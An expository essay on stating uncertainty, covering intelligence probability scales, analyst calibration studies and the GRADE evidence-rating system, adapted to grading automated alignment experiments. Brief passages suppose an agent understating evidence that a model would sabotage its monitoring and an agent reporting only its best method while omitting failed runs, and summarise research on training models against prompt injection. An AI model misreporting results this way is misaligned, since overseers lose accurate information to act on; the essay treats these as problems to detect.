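For ordinary forecasts, the bands do little harm if readers interpret them correctly. Misread words are a bigger danger than lost precision, and printing the number beside the word, as in "very likely (85%)", addresses both. The exact number matters most near the ends of the scale. A safeguard with a 95% chance of working and one with a 99% chance are both "almost certain" to work, but the first is five times as likely to fail.

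### Confidence levels without a definition

The poor result for three bands matters because many readers treat "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence as probabilities. A 2017 US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election encouraged this reading. As Friedman and colleagues note, it included a scale of probability terms but did not use them in its key judgements. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about how likely this was or about how strong the evidence was.

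The National Intelligence University paper traces this confusion to the directive, which required analysts to state confidence levels but never defined them. Most agencies agreed on three levels but used different criteria to choose among them. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how difficult the question was or whether someone might be deceiving them. The same evidence could therefore lead one agency to state "high" confidence and another to state "moderate".

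The National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates, printed definitions of its confidence levels in its reports, and Marchio reproduces them. High confidence generally meant high-quality information "and/or" a question that allowed a solid judgement. Moderate meant credible and plausible information without enough quality or corroboration for a higher rating, and low meant questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated information. The "and/or" is a weakness because a judgement on an easy question could be rated high even if the sources were poor.

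According to the university's paper, most reports appeared to end up at "moderate". The paper gives no count, so this is an impression from people who knew the system, but analysts did have an incentive to choose the middle level, because they rarely have to defend it when the criteria are unclear. An agent told only to "state high, moderate or low confidence" might well do the same, and a grader would learn nothing from identical ratings.

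The 2015 rule about separate sentences was meant to clear up the confusion, but agencies were still revising their guidance in December 2018. The university's paper discusses improving the guidance, rebuilding the levels, replacing them or doing nothing, and leaves the choice to readers.

One of the paper's examples also exposes a deeper disagreement. The paper accepts saying "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence, but calls it nonsensical to say that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade and then express low confidence in this judgement.

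In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, Hayden had no doubt that the site belonged to a weapons programme, but he gave that judgement with low confidence because he had found no other part of such a programme. Bush decided not to strike because the administration's policy required an imminent threat.

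Whether Hayden's statement was nonsense depends on what "confidence" means.

### Three things confidence could mean

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the word combines three separate ideas.

**Reliability of the evidence** is how much a judgement rests on evidence about the case rather than on the analyst's prior beliefs. A doctor may think a patient almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease because so few people have it. After a long series of negative tests, the doctor might give a similar probability, but it would now rest largely on the test results. Hayden's statement makes sense under this meaning, since general knowledge about Syria can make a conclusion nearly certain even when there is little direct evidence.

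**Range of reasonable opinion** is how widely informed people could differ about the probability. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA team searching for him put the chance that he was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%. Morell put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why the estimates differed, Morell explained that recent successes had made the counterterrorism officials confident, while the Iraq failure had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

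**Responsiveness to new information** is how much the estimate might change after further work, given the time and money available. In late 2010, Obama asked for more intelligence on the compound. By the following spring, officials had run out of practical ways to get it, and every week of delay gave bin Laden another chance to leave. The evidence was still circumstantial and opinions still differed, but waiting was unlikely to add much information. At al-Kibar, by contrast, the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so waiting carried little risk and might have resolved the uncertainty.

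An objection from decision theory is that a person choosing between two actions now needs only the probability. A 70% chance justifies the same bet whether it comes from a large study or a guess. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this for the bet itself, but reply that officials also have to justify harmful actions to other people, so the reliability of the evidence and the range of opinion also matter. Officials must also decide whether to act now or investigate further, which depends on how much the estimate could change.

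To see whether readers would use the distinctions, they ran an experiment with 223 national security professionals at the US National War College. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a terrorist threat to air travel. The descriptions randomly varied the stated probability, the amount of reliable evidence, how much analysts disagreed and whether more investigation could change the estimate.

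All four affected the participants' answers. Support for action depended on the probability, the disagreement and the possible effect of new information, while the result for reliable evidence narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The possible effect of new information influenced judgments about whether to gather more information first at least twice as much as it influenced any other answer. In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public could tell the three ideas apart when making their own forecasts.

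The experiments involved hypothetical decisions and tested whether people use the information, not whether analysts get it right. They still suggest that using one word for all three ideas leaves out information readers want.

Responsiveness is particularly useful for automated research because an agent can often gather more evidence. Suppose an agent gives an 85% chance that lying will fall by at least 5 points on average over five new training runs. It might add, "One trial run would take a day. A good result would raise our estimate to about 95%, and a bad one would lower it to about 60%." A research manager can then decide whether the trial run is worth a day of computing.

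A grader can check such a statement for consistency before the run. The agent's present estimate should equal the average of its possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. If the estimate is 85% now and would move to 95% after a good result or 60% after a bad one, the agent must expect a good result about 71% of the time, since 0.71 × 95 + 0.29 × 60 is about 85. If the agent says that good and bad results are equally likely, its present estimate should be about 78%.

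The same arithmetic explains why the university's paper found the Sylvania statement nonsensical. An analyst who is 97% sure can give at most a 6% chance to new evidence lowering the estimate to 50% or less. Any higher chance would bring the average of the possible later estimates below 97%. Someone who thinks the estimate could easily fall that far shouldn't call the event almost certain. So "almost certain" and "low confidence" conflict under the third meaning, though both can be true under the first.

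An agent can avoid this dispute by replacing the confidence level with an explanation of what its estimate is based on and how much more evidence could change it. For example, it could write, "This estimate is based on one training run, and a second could move it to 60% or 95%." If a developer's template also requires a level, the template should define each level by stated criteria. GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, has a more explicit set of reasons for lowering a rating.

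### How well calibrated human analysts are

A good format doesn't make the probabilities accurate. Two large studies have measured the accuracy of officials' judgements, with opposite results.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from about six years of Canadian government reports on the Middle East and Africa. Fifteen analysts had written numerical probabilities in the internal versions, and outside experts determined what had happened. About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and the probabilities were on average about 13 points from perfect calibration. Most of this error came from underconfidence, meaning the probabilities were too close to 50%. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

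*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgements. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

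The officials did know something, since the statements they rated as more probable were true more often. But they were so overconfident that about 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

They also tended to believe whatever statement they read. One group might estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, while another estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should have added to 100%, but over 280 such questions they came to 110%. An auditor could ask an agent about a claim and its opposite in separate sessions to look for the same bias.

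A short warning reduced officials' errors. Those chosen at random to spend about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident had an average error score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. Both groups still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time, which would have scored 0.250. The study did not test whether the improvement lasted.

Using words instead of numbers did not fix the problem either. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

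The most obvious reason for the different results is how the judgements were produced. The survey collected quick personal reactions, whereas the Canadian analysts worked on their own regions, consulted other experts and had to defend their forecasts to managers before release. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to answer to sceptical readers made the analysts more careful.

Question difficulty may explain some of the gap. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the Canadian analysts chose many of their own forecasts, whereas the officials answered set survey questions. Mandel and Barnes reject easy questions as the main explanation because their analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts. But those forecasts were harder only relative to the analysts' other forecasts, and could still have been easier than the survey questions.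 Only a study that put the same questions through both processes could separate the causes.

Review does not guarantee good calibration. Friedman cites an analysis of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, which found that the judgements were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. A study of 99 forecasts by US analysts found overconfidence in some areas and underconfidence in others.

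The Canadian result also covers only some of what analysts write. The researchers began with 3,881 judgements but did not score the quarter or so that explained past or current events, or conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". About 16% of the remaining forecasts had no number because they used words like "could" or "might", and about a fifth of the numerical ones were too vague to tell whether they came true. Treating the forecasts without numbers as 50% raised the error score from 0.074 to 0.097, which is still good.

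The missing explanations are a bigger problem for anyone applying the result to alignment. Agents often explain in their reports why a method worked, and a good record on predictions is little evidence that those explanations are accurate. The Kosmos study similarly found that the system's interpretations were much less accurate than its data analysis.

### What underconfidence costs

Mandel and Barnes argue that overconfidence usually does more harm than underconfidence in intelligence, but underconfidence also does harm, because readers get less information than the analyst has. If an agent states a 65% chance of success for remedies that work 90% of the time, a developer may run unnecessary tests or abandon a good remedy.

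Underconfidence can also be dangerous in safety work. Suppose an agent's evidence justifies a 95% chance that a model will sabotage its monitoring system, but the agent reports 60%. The lower estimate makes the warning easier to overrule, so caution in stating the finding can lead people to be less cautious about the model. An agent that moves every estimate towards 50% weakens its warnings as well as its reassurances.

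A consistent bias can be corrected. Mandel and Barnes reduced the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 points by replacing each probability with a more extreme one from the same scale. For example, 75% became 90%, and 25% became 10%. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they derived it from, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

They warn other organisations to study their own forecasts before adopting the correction. It would have made the overconfident judgements of the officials in Friedman's survey even worse. Judgements could also be corrected twice if readers have already learned to treat a source's "likely" as "very likely". The same warnings apply to automated researchers. Their developers would need each agent's own record before adjusting its probabilities, and a new record whenever they changed the underlying model.

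## Rating a body of evidence with GRADE

GRADE's four levels of certainty, unlike the confidence levels in Directive 203, have published criteria, including a fixed list of reasons for moving from one level to another. An informal group of researchers began developing GRADE in 2000 to replace a confusing collection of rival systems. More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now use or endorse it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. The group discourages modified versions, so a rating adapted to alignment experiments needs a different name.

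The official guidance grew over two decades into a large set of articles, some of them out of date. In 2025, Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's developers, and his colleagues published Core GRADE, a seven-article series in the *BMJ* that reduces the system to what a rater needs to compare one treatment with one alternative. The Working Group has not formally endorsed this version. The rules described here come from Core GRADE unless another source is named.

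### The question, the outcome and the threshold

Raters first write a question in four parts, which *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) calls PICO (population, intervention, comparison and outcome). For example, in patients with pneumonia (population), do corticosteroids (intervention) prevent more deaths (outcome) than care without them (comparison)? The Working Group asks for a separate rating for each outcome that matters to the decision, including harms. A trial that loses touch with many patients may still count deaths accurately while measuring quality of life badly.

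The rater then chooses one of the two thresholds in *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The null is no effect, and the minimal important difference (MID) is the smallest change in an outcome that patients consider important. The rater asks how certain it is that the treatment has an important effect if the best estimate of the effect is larger than the MID, or little or no effect if the estimate is smaller.

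Core GRADE therefore rates confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold, or within a range such as "too small to matter". Until 2017, GRADE instead defined certainty as confidence that the estimate itself was accurate.

Together, the pneumonia trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with corticosteroids, with a 95% interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The whole interval lies on the beneficial side of zero, so a rater who asks only whether the drugs save any lives has no reason to lower the rating for imprecision, and neither does a rater who uses an MID of 5 deaths per 1,000. With an MID of 10, the interval includes effects too small to count as important, so the rater lowers the rating by one level. Each threshold makes the rating apply to a different claim about the same data, so a rating is hard to interpret unless the threshold is printed beside it.

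Choosing an MID means deciding how much a benefit is worth, and Guyatt and colleagues want that decision to reflect patients' values. They also insist on using absolute effects. A treatment that halves a risk might lower it from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, and patients may care much more about the first reduction.

### Four levels and two starting points

Each level has standard wording. With the MID as the threshold, a beneficial effect reads as follows.

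| Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | The treatment likely has an important benefit |
| Low | The treatment may have an important benefit |
| Very low | We are very uncertain about whether the treatment has a benefit |

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups should be similar in other ways. Outside a trial, doctors and patients decide, and the people who get the treatment may have been healthier to begin with. Researchers can adjust for differences they measured but not for those they missed. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, consider this problem so widespread that they start all non-randomised studies two levels below randomised trials.

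Under GRADE, a study without a comparison group can still provide high-certainty evidence about harms that almost never happen without the treatment. One such study followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy and found serious bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. Its evidence is high-certainty because people who have not had a colonoscopy rarely suffer either event in a given month.

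### Risk of bias and publication bias

A rater considers five reasons to lower the rating from its starting level. One is risk of bias, which means that flaws in a study's design or conduct could have pushed its result in one direction. For example, doctors who know which patients are taking a new drug may give them more of other treatments too.

The rater first classifies each study as having a low or high risk of bias, then checks how much weight each group carries in the combined estimate. If the high-risk studies carry most of the weight (the suggested cut-offs are 55% and 65%), the rater keeps all the studies and usually lowers the rating. If the low-risk studies carry a substantial share, the rater does not lower the rating, but compares the two groups' results to decide which studies to use. When the results are similar, the flaws probably had little effect on them, so the rater uses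 all the studies. When they differ, the rater uses only the low-risk studies.

A review of corticosteroids and time in hospital for pneumonia took the last of these approaches. Six trials at high risk of bias, with 359 patients, suggested that the drugs shortened the stay by 4.4 days, while three trials at low risk, with 1,288 patients, suggested a reduction of one day. The reviewers used the one-day estimate and did not change the rating.

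The direction of a bias also matters. In trials that added primaquine to malaria treatment, doctors knew who was taking the drug and would probably have blamed it for more side effects than it caused. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so this bias was no reason to doubt the result.

Publication bias arises when researchers or companies publish favourable results and withhold the rest. One study checked how journals reported 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive.

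A rater usually can't see the missing studies, but can look for signs of them in a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly around the large ones, so a gap where small, unfavourable studies ought to be is suspicious. Statistical tests for such a gap need at least ten studies and still produce false alarms and misses. Guyatt and colleagues therefore allow only two verdicts, "undetected" and "strongly suspected". They advise raters to consider lowering the rating when all the studies are small and industry paid for most of them.

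### Inconsistency

Inconsistency is unexplained disagreement between studies. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) tells raters to check how far apart the studies' estimates are, how much their confidence intervals overlap, and whether the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

Thirteen trials tested injections of local anaesthetic around the knee after joint replacement. On average, the injections reduced pain by 14 points on a 100-point scale, but the trials' results ranged from no reduction to 36 points. Twelve of the 13 trials favoured the injections, so a rater asking whether they reduce pain at all would not lower the certainty rating. If the rater asked instead whether the reduction is important, using a minimal important difference (MID) of 10 points, eight trials found an important reduction and five did not, so the rater would lower the rating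 by one level.

A common statistic, I², gives the percentage of the variation between results that is not due to chance, but it is a poor substitute for looking at the results. In the knee trials I² was 95%, which suggests severe disagreement, but the disagreement hardly matters for the first question. I² can also be misleadingly high when every study is precise.

Sometimes studies disagree because their patients or treatments differ. Reviewers should write down at most about three such explanations before seeing the results, and predict which group will benefit more. If an explanation proves credible, they rate the evidence for each group separately. Reviewers of HIV treatment in people with tuberculosis had reason to expect that starting early would be worse for patients with very weak immune systems. The results leaned the other way, though chance could explain the difference. If the reviewers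 had looked at the data first, they could easily have found a theory to fit it.

Raters never lower the rating for inconsistency when there is only one study, because there are no other results to compare it with. A second study might still produce different results.

### Indirectness and surrogate outcomes

Evidence is indirect when the studies' population, intervention, comparison or outcome differs from the one in the question. Raters need to lower their certainty rating only if the mismatch is likely to change the effect substantially. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) note in *Core GRADE 5* that a treatment's relative effect is usually similar in different kinds of patients, so differences in age or other illnesses often matter little.

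Randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 found that antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19. The virus then mutated, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies had become much worse at neutralising it. The guideline panel concluded that the old trial results were very indirect evidence about patients infected with the mutated virus.

The greatest concern is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for something patients care about. Bone density is a surrogate for fractures, and blood sugar for the complications of diabetes. Similarly, an alignment proxy is a surrogate for behaviour in deployment. Researchers use surrogates because they are faster or cheaper to measure, but treatments that improve them often do not help patients.

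Some treatments have done worse than that. People with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (1991) compared two of these drugs with placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs were known to suppress. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

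The irregular beats predicted death, but suppressing them did not prevent it. A rater therefore has to judge whether changing the surrogate will change the real outcome, and a correlation between the two is not enough to show that. This judgment determines how many levels to lower the rating. In advanced kidney disease, Guyatt and colleagues would lower it two levels for a trial that measured blood calcium and phosphate instead of fractures, but perhaps only one for a trial that measured bone density.

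### Imprecision and optimal information size

Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance. A rater lowers the rating by one level if the 95% interval crosses the threshold, and usually by two if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

For example, a review compared reduced and standard doses of corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The reduced dose led to an estimated 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the confidence interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. If the minimal important difference (MID) is 10 deaths per 1,000, the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, so imprecision alone makes the certainty low. Guyatt and colleagues suggest checking the rating against GRADE's standard wording. Here, "may reduce deaths" seems right and "likely reduces deaths" seems too strong.

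A confidence interval can also make an estimate look more certain than it is, because early trials sometimes show very large effects that aren't reproduced in later trials. If the interval doesn't cross the threshold but the treatment appears to cut a risk by more than 40%, or perhaps 30%, the rater should compare the number of patients with the optimal information size. This is the number a single well-planned trial would need to detect a modest effect, usually a 20% or 25% reduction in risk. The calculation normally allows a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect.

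In an invented example, 30 of 300 untreated patients and 12 of 300 treated patients died. The apparent reduction is 60%, with an interval from about 23% to 79%, which excludes zero. But a trial would need about 2,000 patients in each group to detect a fall in the death rate from 10% to 7.5%. Here each group has only 300, so the rater lowers the rating by at least one level. Under a further rule, the rater considers lowering it by two levels when the top of the interval for the relative risk is at least three times the bottom. That rule applies here because the interval runs from 0.21 to 0.77.

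For outcomes on a continuous scale, such as pain, a rule of thumb is 400 patients per group.

### Reasons to rate up

If the rater has found no reason to lower the rating of non-randomised evidence, it can move up from low for reasons such as a large effect. Modelling studies suggest that hidden differences between groups are unlikely to produce a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5, so a rater can consider going up one level beyond those points, and two levels above 5 or below 0.2. Studies of sleeping position found that the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which justifies moderate certainty without a randomised trial.

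Another reason to raise a rating is a dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment produces more of the effect. A gradient can mislead, as when studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee because smoking caused the cancer and heavier smokers drank more coffee. The Working Group also lists raising the rating when the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

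### One rating from start to finish

Mitral stenosis is a narrowing of one of the heart's valves. Doctors can widen the valve by surgery or by passing an instrument through a blood vessel. Patients want to know which procedure better prevents the symptoms of heart failure over the long term. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review that tried to answer this question.

The reviewers found six randomised trials with 458 patients. The trials had measured the area of the valve opening after 30 months rather than long-term symptoms, since people with a larger opening generally have fewer symptoms. The average difference between the procedures was 0.13 square centimetres, with an interval from 0.09 in favour of one procedure to 0.35 in favour of the other. The reviewers inferred from this that there was little or no difference in symptoms.

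| Step | Reason | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | All six trials were randomised | High |
| Indirectness | The trials measured valve area, not symptoms | Moderate |
| Imprecision | The interval is too wide | Low |
| Inconsistency | The trials disagreed with one another | Very low |

They did not rate the evidence down for risk of bias or publication bias, but doing so would have made no difference because it was already rated very low, the lowest GRADE rating.

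The three reasons show what would improve the evidence: trials that follow patients' symptoms for years, more patients, and an explanation of why the results differ. But the published summary doesn't specify how large a difference in valve area would matter to patients, so a reader can't check the decision on imprecision. It also lists "Little or no difference in symptoms" next to a rating of very low. The standard wording for that level is "we are very uncertain", and someone who reads only the result could conclude that the procedures work equally well.

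### Why certainty is separate from a recommendation

GRADE also rates recommendations as strong or conditional. Andrews (2013) defines a recommendation's strength as how confident one can be that the desirable consequences of a treatment outweigh the undesirable ones. The strength depends on the certainty of the evidence, the size of the benefits and harms, and what patients value.

A trial of more than 84,000 people found that inviting them to have a colonoscopy lowered the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, or about 2 fewer cases per 1,000 people over ten years. Guyatt and colleagues observe that some people might not consider this worth the burden of screening. More certainty about the figure would not make screening worthwhile for them.

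In general, *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty and allows them on low-certainty evidence only in special circumstances. A strong recommendation can rest on indirect evidence, as it did for the covid-19 antibodies. Nobody had tested the drugs in patients with the new variants, but the panel thought they were very unlikely to work and strongly recommended against them.

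If a single grade covered both how good the evidence is and how strongly to recommend a treatment, a rater who favoured the treatment could express that preference by calling the evidence strong. With separate grades, the rater can write, "We should act on this now, although the evidence is poor."

### Whether raters agree

*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different people reach the same rating. Ten students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group completed two training exercises. Each then assessed the evidence for 16 outcomes alone, first recording an overall impression and then applying GRADE. The researchers scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect.

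| Method | Students | Working Group members |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impression, two raters | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| GRADE, two raters | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| GRADE, three raters | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| GRADE, four raters | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Experts who relied on their impressions agreed with each other no more than students did, which suggests that the procedure helps more than experience does. Having randomly paired raters discuss the evidence and submit a joint rating did not improve agreement further.

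The improvement may be partly due to task order, since everyone applied GRADE on a second look at the same evidence. The raters were also few and newly trained, and more than half belonged to the group that developed the system. Most importantly, the study measured agreement between raters, and people who follow the same rules can agree on a wrong rating.

### Whether higher-rated findings last

If GRADE's certainty levels mean what they appear to mean, new trials should overturn high-certainty findings less often than low-certainty ones. Two studies have tested this, and their results were discouraging.

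In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015), Gartlehner and colleagues started with treatment effects that Cochrane, a publisher of medical reviews, had rated as high certainty. They prepared 160 sets of evidence of varying quality about those effects, and experienced reviewers graded each set using a US government version of GRADE. Estimates with high grades agreed with the high-certainty estimates less often than expected, and those with low grades agreed more often.

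The study also measured how well the grades separated estimates that held up from those that did not. If we pick one estimate of each kind at random, the one that held up would always rank higher with perfect grades, and half the time with useless ones. In the study, it ranked higher between 56% and 58% of the time, depending on the analysis.

Djulbegovic and colleagues (2022) compared about 200 original Cochrane reviews with their updates. The odds that a rating changed in the update were about 2.1 times as high for low or very low ratings as for moderate or high ones. But effect sizes did not systematically differ between low-certainty and high-certainty evidence. This is weaker evidence against GRADE than it seems, because a low rating means the estimate could be wrong in either direction, and such errors can cancel out in an average. Still, the study found no clear sign that effect sizes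 changed more in the update when the original rating was low.

Neither study directly tested Core GRADE's definition, under which a rated claim remains true even if the estimate changes a lot, as long as it stays on the same side of a threshold. A fair test would record the threshold at the time of the rating and later check which side the effect was on. Until someone does this on a large scale, it is safer to treat a GRADE level as an organised list of known weaknesses than as a forecast of whether later evidence will support a finding.

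### Criticisms and replies

Critics have long objected that GRADE puts too much weight on study design. A careful study of 100,000 patients starts two levels below a small, careless trial because nobody randomised the patients. GRADE's developers reply that the careless trial will lose levels for its flaws, while the unrandomised study can gain levels if it finds a large effect. They also accept an alternative tool, ROBINS-I, which requires raters to examine hidden differences between groups directly, and say that both approaches should lead to the same final rating. But they report that review teams often use ROBINS-I incorrectly, so the ratings may well differ in practice.

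A more serious criticism is that the steps can hide a judgement the rater has already made. In three reviews described by Guyatt and colleagues, one rated a study at high risk of bias overall if it had a single serious problem, another required two, and the third required three. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable, and ask reviewers to state and explain their choice.

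In a question on Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page, a reviewer with a single small trial and very few events felt that following the rules produced too high a rating. Guyatt replied that if a rating conflicts with the reviewer's intuition, the reviewer has misapplied GRADE, because ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people making them. He suggested several ways to reach a rating of very low, including going down three levels for imprecision. In another answer, he said he would go down two levels for imprecision if the evidence had no other problems, but that one level might be enough if there were other problems and the overall rating would otherwise seem too low.

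This means a rater can choose the final level first and adjust the steps to reach it. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* defends the framework on the grounds that it makes raters' reasoning visible, even though nobody can apply it mechanically and two people may reasonably disagree. This is a good defence if the written reasons are the real ones. An auditor can test that by asking the rater for a decision on each of the five reasons for rating down before the rater states an overall level.

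A letter responding to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of GRADE to lend credibility to badly designed trials. Its main example is a US recommendation for breast cancer screening, which the letter acknowledges did not formally use GRADE. GRADE's rules do allow raters to penalise poor designs. For example, of 49 US trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, seven began enrolling patients into a control group after an earlier trial had shown that the control treatment was inferior. Raters using Core GRADE would rate such evidence down for indirectness, but only if they noticed the problem.

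GRADE also doesn't attach probabilities to its levels. "Likely" means 55–80% in a US intelligence report, but in a GRADE summary it means only moderate certainty. "May", the word for low certainty, could suggest 20% to one reader and 60% to another. Gartlehner's team had to survey people about how often findings at each level should hold up, because GRADE gives no figures to test.

Guyatt and colleagues considered more numerical methods for at least one step, estimating how a change in a surrogate would affect patients, but left them out of Core GRADE because they expected only a marginal gain in rigour. That may be reasonable for a guideline panel, which can discuss the evidence before deciding. But checking a rater's calibration requires stated probabilities, so a GRADE-style level needs one beside it.

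## Grading an alignment experiment with both systems

The intelligence scales give a reader a probability to act on, and GRADE gives reasons to trust or doubt the evidence. An alignment report can use both systems if it keeps their results in separate sentences.

| | Intelligence scales | GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| What the writer rates | One judgement | All the evidence on one outcome, against a stated threshold |
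| Criteria | None fixed, either for the probability or for Directive 203's confidence levels | A starting level, five reasons to lower it and a few to raise it |
| Whether anyone can score the result | Yes for the probability, once the truth is known; no for the confidence level | Not directly, because no level has a stated chance of being right |
| What a reader can do with it | Weigh the costs and benefits of acting now | Find the weak points and choose the next experiment |

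The obvious combination keeps the probability and replaces the undefined confidence level with a grade based on GRADE's criteria.

The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, are a precedent for using two scales. In the fourth report, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), one working group mostly used likelihood, another combined likelihood with confidence, and the third described the amount of evidence and how far the literature agreed. The IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2017), which came out of a July 2010 meeting, gave all three groups the same two scales for the fifth report. Likelihood is a probability expressed in words. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on agreement among experts.

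"Likely" in an IPCC report means a chance of at least 66%, so it can describe a 95% chance, which an American intelligence report would call "almost certain". This difference is another reason to give the probability as a number.

The IPCC's confidence scale is loose. Canada in Changing Climate's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report* explains the same scales and describes the relationship between evidence, agreement and confidence as flexible, with "fuzzy boundaries" between levels. That may suit scientists who spend years debating a chapter. But when an agent writes fifty reports a week, graders need criteria they can check quickly, and GRADE's are closer to that.

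### GRADE's criteria in alignment terms

An evidence grade is a GRADE-style rating adapted to alignment experiments.

When an agent trains one copy of a model and compares it with the original, the two differ only in that training. This is even better control than a randomised trial has, so the experiment starts with a grade of high. A comparison between models from different developers starts at low because the models differ in many ways besides the method under study.

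The five reasons for lowering a grade translate as follows.

| Reason | Example in medicine | Examples in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Doctors know who is taking the drug | Test questions leak into the training data; the agent reports the best of many methods; the comparison method gets less tuning |
| Publication bias | Companies withhold unfavourable trials | The report omits failed runs or methods |
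| Inconsistency | Trials disagree | A method works on one benchmark or model family but not on another |
| Indirectness | Trials measure bone density, not fractures | The agent tests a small model in place of a large one, or an alignment proxy in place of real use |
| Imprecision | Too few patients | Too few training runs or test questions |

Leaked test data distorts the comparison most when only one of the two copies has trained on it. If the agent put questions similar to the benchmark's into its training data, only the trained copy benefits, and its score can rise without any change in how it behaves elsewhere. Leakage from before the experiment matters less because it gives the trained and untrained copies the same advantage.

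Selecting the best of many methods can resemble publication bias, but it needs a different remedy. An agent that tries 40 methods and reports only the best has hidden 39 results, and publishing the full list fixes that. Even then, the best method's score is probably too high, because good luck helped it rank first. A grader should lower the grade once for this inflated score, under risk of bias, and remove the penalty when the agent retests the method on new questions.

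For claims about a training method, imprecision depends mainly on the number of training runs. Suppose the drop in lying varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points. The 95% interval around the average then extends about 5 points either side with five runs and about 10 with three. With two runs it extends about 36, because two results are a very poor guide to how much runs vary. A single run gives no such interval, however many test questions the agent uses.

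Indirectness will often be the largest problem, since a result on one benchmark may not carry over even to another benchmark for the same failure. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents train a model to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in data that the model reads. The agents could see their score on only one benchmark. Their best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third. The result was similar for jailbreaks. Three teams, each working on a different benchmark, trained and scored 453 methods in total. Each team's best method improved the score on its own benchmark, but its average change on three others was close to zero.

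A sensible default is to lower the grade by one level for a moderate change of model or test, and by two when a claim about real use is based on a single benchmark. GRADE's reasons for raising a rating will seldom matter, because most of these experiments start at high.

### An adapted version in machine learning

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, November 2026) adapted GRADE's five domains for a review of 2,289 studies of model routing. Routing means choosing which part of a model, which model or which agent handles an input.

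They found no standard tool for judging bias in machine-learning papers, so they built one. It covers the fairness of the comparison, repeated runs, completeness of results, whether the routing itself caused the gain, leaked test data, and reproducibility. Of the 2,184 studies with an experimental comparison, the tool placed 38% at high risk of bias and 51% at low risk.

Mai and colleagues left two of the problems that matter most in alignment experiments out of their overall judgement and reported them separately. Only 25% of the studies reported repeated runs or intervals for their main comparisons, and 95% of the studies built on pretrained language models did not address whether test data had leaked. If the tool had required repeated runs for a low-risk rating, at most a quarter of the studies could have received that rating.

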